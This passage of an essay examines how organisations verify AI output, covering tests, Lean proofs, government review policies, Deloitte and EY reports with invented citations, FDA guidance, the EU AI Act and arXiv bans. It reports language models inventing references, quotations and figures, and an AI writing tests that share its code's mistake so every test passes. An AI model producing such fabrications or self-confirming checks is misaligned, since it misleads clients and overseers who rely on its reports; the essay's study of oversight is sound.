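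Bodkin and colleagues expect staff to check more if they know they may be audited. They cite evidence that people who felt accountable checked more, although telling pilots that they were accountable made no significant difference. No AI developer has yet tried the audits, which would measure whether staff understand what the AI produced, not whether it is correct.

### What tests establish without understanding

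If people cannot read all the code, they can let machines check more of it. In some cases, tests can replace reading entirely. For example, a teacher might have a program that converts whole percentages from 0 to 100 into grades. She can list the right grade for each of the 101 possible inputs, run the program on all of them, and accept it without reading the code if the results all match. She still has to understand the grading rules.

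Most programs have too many possible inputs to test them all. Two 32-bit numbers have about 18 billion billion possible combinations, which would take about 585 years to test at a billion per second. Developers therefore test a few cases and assume that the rest will behave similarly. A grading program that wrongly uses "more than 90" instead of "90 or more" passes tests that use scores of 85 and 95, but it gives the wrong grade to a student who scored exactly 90.

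The tests can also be wrong. Suppose a shop wants a discount on orders over £100, and the AI takes this to include orders of exactly £100. If it writes both the code and the tests, it will probably make the same mistake in each, and every test will pass. The tests count as verification only if someone takes the expected answers from the shop's rules.

Of the 20 practitioners Lyu and colleagues interviewed, 18 said they lacked a trustworthy signal of whether an agent's output was good. They described teams treating existing tests as the standard simply because the tests existed, even when the tests were out of date and rejected a better solution. Tests of a program's output also reveal little about whether the program is secure or maintainable. One recommended practice, which 75% of survey respondents rated effective, is to decide how to check the result before giving an agent the task. This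 stops developers from choosing a standard that the finished code happens to meet.

### When a machine checks the proof

A formal proof can cover all the inputs that a test suite couldn't reach. LLVM's policy includes the example of a contribution that came with a proof from Alive2, a tool that tries to prove that optimised code behaves like the original. LLVM describes such a proof as a strong signal of value and correctness. A reviewer can rely on the proof instead of asking the contributor why the change is safe, whether or not a language model wrote the change.

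Mathematics offers the clearest case. In Lean, a programming language for mathematics, an author writes a theorem and its proof in a form that a computer can check. A small program called the kernel confirms that each step follows from the definitions, the axioms and earlier results. The check is the same whether a professor or an AI system wrote the proof, and whether or not anyone finds the argument intuitive. If the only question is whether the formal statement is true, the responsible person no longer needs her own reasons for believing it.

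She still has to check that the formal statement means what she claims in ordinary language. In Lean's natural numbers, for example, 3 − 5 equals 0 because there are no negative numbers, so a theorem can be true in Lean but false under the usual meaning of subtraction. An author can also prove a theorem about all numbers that are both greater than 5 and less than 3. The kernel would accept each step of the proof, but the theorem holds whatever it says about these numbers, because none exist.

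A reader should also confirm that the proof is complete. Lean lets an author leave a placeholder for a missing step, though it gives a warning, and add axioms that may assume the result being proved. Software can list both the placeholders and the added axioms. Judging whether a definition captures the intended idea requires someone who knows the subject, but reading the statement and its definitions is usually much quicker than reading the whole proof.

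Some, but not all, of the 722 mathematical manuscripts that OpenAI released in October 2026 have Lean proofs. If a paper's main theorem has a complete Lean proof, a mathematician can concentrate on whether the formal theorem matches the one in the text. Otherwise, someone has to follow the argument itself. Checking all 722 by hand would take nearly 14 years of work if a specialist needed a week for each, so every proof that a machine can check frees scarce reviewers for the rest.

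Even with a perfect match, a kernel cannot show whether the result is new, whether it matters, or what idea makes the proof work. A journal may reasonably want an author who can answer those questions. If the journal only needs the theorem to be true, requiring her to explain every step would make more work for her and add little certainty.

Very little of the work that organisations give to AI can be stated precisely enough to prove. Someone can prove that a sorting program always puts its list in order, but the claim that a new training method will make a model more honest depends on evidence from experiments. Similarly, Lean could confirm that the broadband analyst calculated 62% correctly from the survey file, but it could not establish whether those customers left because of price.

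## Reports, government, medicine and science: matching the requirement to the stakes

No machine can prove most of what goes into a government memo, a consultant's report or a diagnosis, so organisations in these fields have to decide how much checking to demand, who should do it and what happens to people who skip it. Their answers differ widely, and some of the differences make sense.

### What two governments ask of their staff

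The State of Oregon's *Human in the loop documentation* (2026) makes the amount of checking depend on the risk. Anyone who proposes a use of AI must state what a reviewer will check, who may review it and who gives final approval. For low-risk internal work, the reviewer scans the output and verifies the facts that would cause harm if wrong, such as names, dates, amounts and citations. Before releasing it, she should be able to say honestly, "I am responsible for this. If this is wrong, it's on me."

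That statement establishes who is responsible for the work, while the list of facts to verify does more to make it accurate. Oregon defines human review as confirming that the output is factually correct. An official who has skimmed a ten-page summary and verified six dates cannot confirm that, though she can still honestly accept the blame for any errors.

In many cases, Oregon accepts an ordinary approval, such as sending a document or closing a ticket, as evidence of review. Agencies log reviews only for uses they think need a log. If someone finds a mistake a year later, the agency may know who released the document but not what that person checked. The Oregon document sets no penalty.

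For repetitive jobs, such as extracting text from scanned forms, checking a sample may be enough. Suppose an AI system reads 10,000 forms and a reviewer checks 200 at random. If she finds errors in two, she can estimate that about 100 forms contain errors, but she has corrected only two. She could also miss a cluster of errors. For example, if the AI misreads most of the 100 handwritten forms, she could miss the pattern because her sample will include only about two of them. An office can accept these errors in an internal index, but not in a system that decides who receives a benefit. Oregon asks for a more detailed account of risks, review and safeguards for any use it flags as higher-risk.

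The US Interior Department has a simpler rule, which took effect in February 2026. McMaster's *Policy on Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence (GenAI)* requires a person to review all AI output that goes into official documents. Staff should also add a line naming the AI tool and the date. Keeping records of AI use is only a best practice, although the public may be able to request prompts and outputs under freedom of information law.

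To catch invented facts, McMaster recommends asking the model for its references and validating its answers against independent sources. Asking for references helps only if someone opens them. The policy specifies no penalty for skipping the review, though ordinary disciplinary rules presumably apply. It suggests that managers explore rewards for staff who accept risk responsibly and so speed up the department's work.

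### Consulting reports and company reports

A client who pays a consultancy for a report relies on the firm's judgement and rarely repeats the research. In July 2025 Australia's employment department published a 237-page Deloitte report on the IT systems that automatically penalise welfare recipients. Castanet's *Deloitte to partially refund Australian government for report with apparent AI-generated errors* describes how Chris Rudge, a health and welfare law researcher at Sydney University, noticed that the report cited a book attributed to a colleague. He had never heard of the book, and its title was outside her field. He then found up to 20 errors, including an invented quotation from a federal judge. After a journalist contacted the department, its deputy secretary, Rishniw, asked Deloitte to respond by the end of the day.

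The department said the report's substance and recommendations had not changed. In the corrected version, Deloitte disclosed that it had used a language model. In its letter of apology, Deloitte (2025) admitted that "appropriate review and oversight processes were not followed", but did not mention AI or say which steps its staff had skipped. According to CFO Dive, the firm repaid a little over A$97,000, or 22%, of a contract originally worth about A$440,000. Deloitte already had a review requirement, so adding another would have achieved little unless someone made sure staff followed it.

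The firm promised "appropriate actions" without describing them. Bloomberg Law's *Australian Lawmakers Question Deloitte and KPMG on AI Misuse* (2025) reported in December that government officials were reviewing Deloitte's place on a list of approved suppliers. The Department of Finance has updated its contract templates, so agencies now choose whether a supplier may use AI. If they allow it, the supplier may use only approved systems, and must check the output and keep detailed records. The department's notice does not mention Deloitte, so the scandal may not have prompted the new templates.

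The government also plans standard clauses that keep consultants fully responsible whether or not they used AI, according to Oberon Review's *New AI plan for the APS sets out expectations for contractors*. Such a clause makes the consultant responsible for a false reference but doesn't help anyone find it. Records would help an agency investigate, but *The DTA's model AI clauses*, a guide by the law firm Mallesons to a set of model clauses for government contracts, warns that suppliers may pass on the cost of keeping them. It also points out that suppliers have to hand over records only while they are still using AI for the agency, so an agency that discovers an error after the work has ended might have no right to see them.

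In 2026 Deloitte got into similar trouble in Western Australia, which had paid it $166,000 to study a proposed merger of three universities. Deloitte disclosed in the study that it had used AI to gather research, summarise information and proofread. UA.News' *Western Australia seeks Deloitte compensation over report errors*, which summarises an investigation by The Guardian, reports that one scenario listed costs of $514 million and $145 million but gave their total as $399 million instead of $659 million. Nobody has shown that AI caused the wrong totals, but checking the addition would have caught them. The state demanded the whole fee back and suspended Deloitte from most government work for three months, according to Head Topics' *Deloitte Banned from WA Government Work After AI Report Errors*. For a firm of Deloitte's size, three months without new contracts probably matters more than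 the refund.

Consultancies also publish reports that no client has paid for. EY's Canadian firm withdrew a marketing study on loyalty programmes because it contained made-up figures and cited a McKinsey report that does not exist, according to The Indian Express' *EY withdraws report over AI hallucination errors, fake data and citations*. The firm loses no fee over an error in such a study, but the error can still mislead people who trust the firm and repeat its figures.

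Fact-checking cannot catch every misleading statement in a company report. Suppose a language model writes that a company's directors expect demand to recover next year. The forecast may be sensible and even come true, but investors read the statement to learn what the directors think, and it misleads them if the directors have never discussed the matter. Falcon Windsor and Insig AI's *Your Precocious Intern*, a 2025 study based on responses from 40 companies and several investors, therefore recommends that AI never write the opinions of management or the board. It allows AI to draft routine disclosures if someone checks everything.

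The study also advises companies to document their use of AI and explain it in the annual report, although the investors disagreed about how useful such disclosure is. Companies face no penalty for ignoring these recommendations, but directors remain accountable for the report no matter who or what drafted it.

### Why medical rules put part of the duty on the maker

A doctor can give her own reasons for following a recommendation only if the software gives her something to reason from. American law takes this into account when it defines a medical device. Software that advises clinicians does not count as a device if it meets four criteria:

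1. It does not process medical images or signals, such as the trace of a heartbeat.
2. It works with medical information such as test results, patient records and clinical guidelines.
3. It supports a professional's decision without replacing her judgement.
4. It lets her independently review the basis for a recommendation, so that she does not rely primarily on the software.

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates devices, and its non-binding guidance of 29 January, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends what makers should supply to meet the fourth criterion. They should identify the intended users and patients and the information the software needs, and explain in plain language how the software reaches its recommendations, what data it relies on and how it performed in clinical studies. For each patient, the software should show relevant gaps, such as missing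 data.

When a program recommends an antibiotic, the doctor should be able to see which guideline it applied, whether it accounted for the patient's allergies, and whether the supporting studies included people of the patient's age. If the program also shows that it had no kidney test result, she can order the test before she prescribes.

Only the software's maker can supply much of this information. A hospital could order the doctor to justify every recommendation she follows, but she cannot work out which patients the maker tested the software on. The maker has a strong legal reason to tell her, because software that fails the fourth criterion is a device and may need the agency's clearance or approval before it goes on sale. The law firm Faegre Drinker (2026) advises companies that the more their software is a "black box" to clinicians, the greater the risk that it will be regulated as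 a device. The maker is therefore responsible for giving the doctor a fair chance to check the advice, though she still answers for her decision.

A maker whose software fails the test can still sell it as a device if it meets the agency's requirements for safety and effectiveness. This is close to London's view that doctors should accept an opaque system if careful tests show that it works. The regulator reviews the evidence for the system's performance because the doctor cannot examine its reasoning.

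Software for urgent decisions fails the fourth criterion because a clinician is unlikely to have time to review the basis of its advice. FDA also argues that automation bias increases under time pressure. It does not intend to regulate a program that estimates a patient's future risk of heart trouble from records such as blood pressure and smoking history, but it treats a similar program that predicts an event in the next 24 hours as a device. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) notes that the agency has not said when a decision becomes time-critical, so a maker whose software informs decisions over several days has to guess whether they count.

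The criterion requires that a doctor be able to review the basis for a recommendation, but it doesn't require her to review it. In several experiments on reliance, explanations led people to accept more advice whether it was right or wrong, and a page about validation studies could have the same effect. The guidance warns makers against overloading clinicians with information and suggests that some will need to test their software with users. The most useful test would include some wrong recommendations and count how many doctors reject them.

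### Human oversight under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act also starts with the maker. Article 14 requires companies to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, stay aware of automation bias, interpret the output correctly, override it and stop the system. Under Article 26, the organisation that uses the system must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Fines for breaking these duties can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher for large companies and whichever is lower for small and medium-sized ones.

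These duties do not apply yet. The EU amended the Act in July 2026, and according to The National Law Review, the new start dates are 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment, credit scoring and biometric identification, and 2 August 2028 for AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate.

The Act is strictest about remote biometric identification, such as using cameras to compare faces in a crowd with a watch list. An organisation may not act on a match until at least two competent people have separately verified and confirmed it, and the system's log must identify them. Suppose cameras scan 100,000 faces, one of which belongs to a wanted person, and the system wrongly matches one innocent person in 1,000. It will produce about 100 false matches and, if it recognises the wanted person, one true match. If a single reviewer confirms 20% of false matches and 95% of true ones,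 about 20 innocent people remain under suspicion. With two reviewers who judge independently, about four do, and the chance of confirming the true match falls from 95% to about 90%.

The second reviewer therefore spares about 16 people, but most of the confirmed matches are still wrong. If both reviewers mistake the same resemblance for a match, the second spares far fewer. Even when both reviewers confirm a match, police should look for other evidence before arresting anyone.

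### Penalties for unchecked papers

Researchers use arXiv, a free online server, to share papers before peer review. In May 2026 it announced that it would ban authors for a year if a paper contained "incontrovertible evidence" that they had not checked AI output. Such evidence includes invented references or a leftover note from a language model telling the author to fill in the real results. CERN Courier (2026) reports that authors can ask for reinstatement after the year. In some cases, they will then have to submit peer-reviewed work, typically three times, before arXiv lifts the restriction.

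Thomas Dietterich, who chairs arXiv's computer science section, defended the penalty in a post quoted by 404 Media. He argued that if the authors did not check the AI's output, nobody can trust anything in the paper. Suppose that 10% of papers contain unchecked AI output, and that an invented reference appears in 30% of these papers and 0.5% of the others. The share of papers with an invented reference that nobody checked is then

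(0.10 × 0.30) / (0.10 × 0.30 + 0.90 × 0.005), or about 87%.

So an invented reference is good evidence of wider carelessness. But not finding one is only slightly reassuring, because about 7% of papers without an invented reference would still contain unchecked output, compared with 10% of all papers.

Better tools may make this clue less useful. The librarian Tay tested 100 references from specialist academic search tools and found that the tools almost never invent papers. But they sometimes cite real papers for claims those papers do not support. An author who copied such references without opening them would probably escape the ban.

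Futurism's *Academics in Meltdown Now That They’re Responsible for AI Hallucinations* (2026) quotes several researchers who object to the policy. The economist James Miller asks how an author can verify a citation in a language he doesn't know, or one on technical material that only his co-author understands. He can at least confirm that the work exists, which would prevent the most obvious offence, and leave the co-author who understands it to judge whether it supports the claim. The International Committee of Medical Journal Editors similarly expects each author to know which co-authors are responsible for which parts of joint work.

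Luca Ambrogioni, who works on AI at the Donders Institute, considers the penalty far too harsh for a single copying mistake in a long paper, particularly if the author then has to get through peer review before posting again. arXiv does make some allowances. It would not suspend every member of a collaboration of thousands because one posted a paper without permission.

The number of papers helps explain why the ban is so severe. Submissions have doubled in two years, according to Gault (2026), and arXiv now limits each author to two new papers a month. Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026) reports that it still received 42,000 new papers in October. Spending ten minutes on each would take 7,000 hours, a month of full-time work for more than 40 people, and the moderators are volunteers. Research integrity experts quoted in Times Higher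 Education's *Ban for authors submitting AI content ‘welcome but unenforceable’* (2026) warned that the ban may be impossible to police at this scale. If a careless author thinks he has a 2% chance of being caught, his expected penalty from a one-year ban is about one week, so a much shorter ban would hardly deter him.

Journals and conferences make similar demands but usually penalise the paper. The medical editors' committee holds human authors responsible for AI-assisted material, and tells them to review it carefully and disclose how they used AI. *Nature* does not accept a language model as an author because a model cannot be accountable for the work. For its 2026 meeting, the International Conference on Learning Representations, a large machine-learning conference, required authors to disclose their use of language models and held them responsible for the content. It warned that it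 could reject papers without review if they broke these rules.

### Five variables

Five variables explain most of these differences. More checking is justified when an error can do more harm. If findings are easy to check independently, an organisation can tell people to open the source; otherwise it has to ask for understanding or evidence from tests. Organisations with a large volume of work tend to rely on sampling or deterrence. If readers rely on the author's judgement, the author needs her own reasons, even when the facts are right. And if nobody can reverse an error, the check has to come before anyone acts on the finding, because a later penalty can't undo the harm.

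The ratings in this table are rough judgements, and individual cases will differ.

| Work | Harm from an error | Independent check | Volume | Reliance on the author's judgement | Can errors be reversed? | Main demand and penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Scanned forms, Oregon | Usually low | Easy | High | Low | Usually | Check a sample; no stated penalty |
| Official documents, Interior Department | Varies | Varies | High | Medium | Varies | Human review; no stated penalty |
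| Consulting report | Can be high | Easy for sources, hard for conclusions | Low | High | Until the client acts | Supplier checks its own work; refund or suspension |
| Directors' opinions in a company report | High | Hard | Low | Very high | Only partly, once investors have traded | Directors supply the opinions; existing legal duties |
| Non-urgent medical advice | High | Possible if the maker shows the basis | High | High | Sometimes | Maker supplies the basis; otherwise device regulation |
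| Urgent medical advice | Very high | Little time | Varies | High | Rarely | Device regulation |
| Remote biometric identification | High | Moderately hard | High | Low | Only partly | Two people confirm a match; fines |
| Paper on arXiv | Usually low | Easy for references, hard for results | Very high | Medium | Partly, by correction or withdrawal | Authors check everything; one-year ban |
| Court filing | High | Easy | High | Medium, since an opponent can reply | Sometimes, on appeal | Open every source; fines or suspension |
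| Code for LLVM | Varies | Tests help, but reading is slow | High | Low | Usually | Contributor understands the code; rejection |

Consulting fits this pattern worst. Clients receive few reports, rely heavily on them and can easily check the sources, so they have good reason to check before they publish or pay. If Deloitte's first report had contained 150 references, checking them at five minutes each would have taken about 12 hours, which would have cost little compared with the A$440,000 fee. Yet the new Australian templates leave quality assurance to the supplier. Deloitte gave up its final instalment after the errors came to light. An agency could instead withhold the final instalment until one of its own staff has opened the references and checked that the totals add up.

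Penalties are also sometimes harsher where the stakes are lower. An author can lose access to arXiv for a year over an invented reference in a paper that hardly anyone reads, while Deloitte kept 78% of its fee for a report to the government that misquoted a judge. arXiv's harshness is partly excusable because it cannot inspect every paper and has to rely on deterrence.

The Interior Department's basic requirement for human review is the same for a briefing slide as for a decision that affects someone's land. Managers may tailor their precautions to high-impact uses, but the policy does not specify what a reviewer should do differently. Oregon's approach is better because it requires someone to decide in advance what the reviewer must check.

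In the EU, the two-person check may not apply where it is needed most, because EU or national law can waive it for law enforcement, migration, border control and asylum if lawmakers consider it disproportionate. A shop that wrongly matches a face may throw a customer out, but police who make the same mistake may jail someone, as they did the man in Detroit. A waiver makes sense when officers have seconds to stop an attack, but much less sense when they have a photograph, a name and a week to prepare the arrest.
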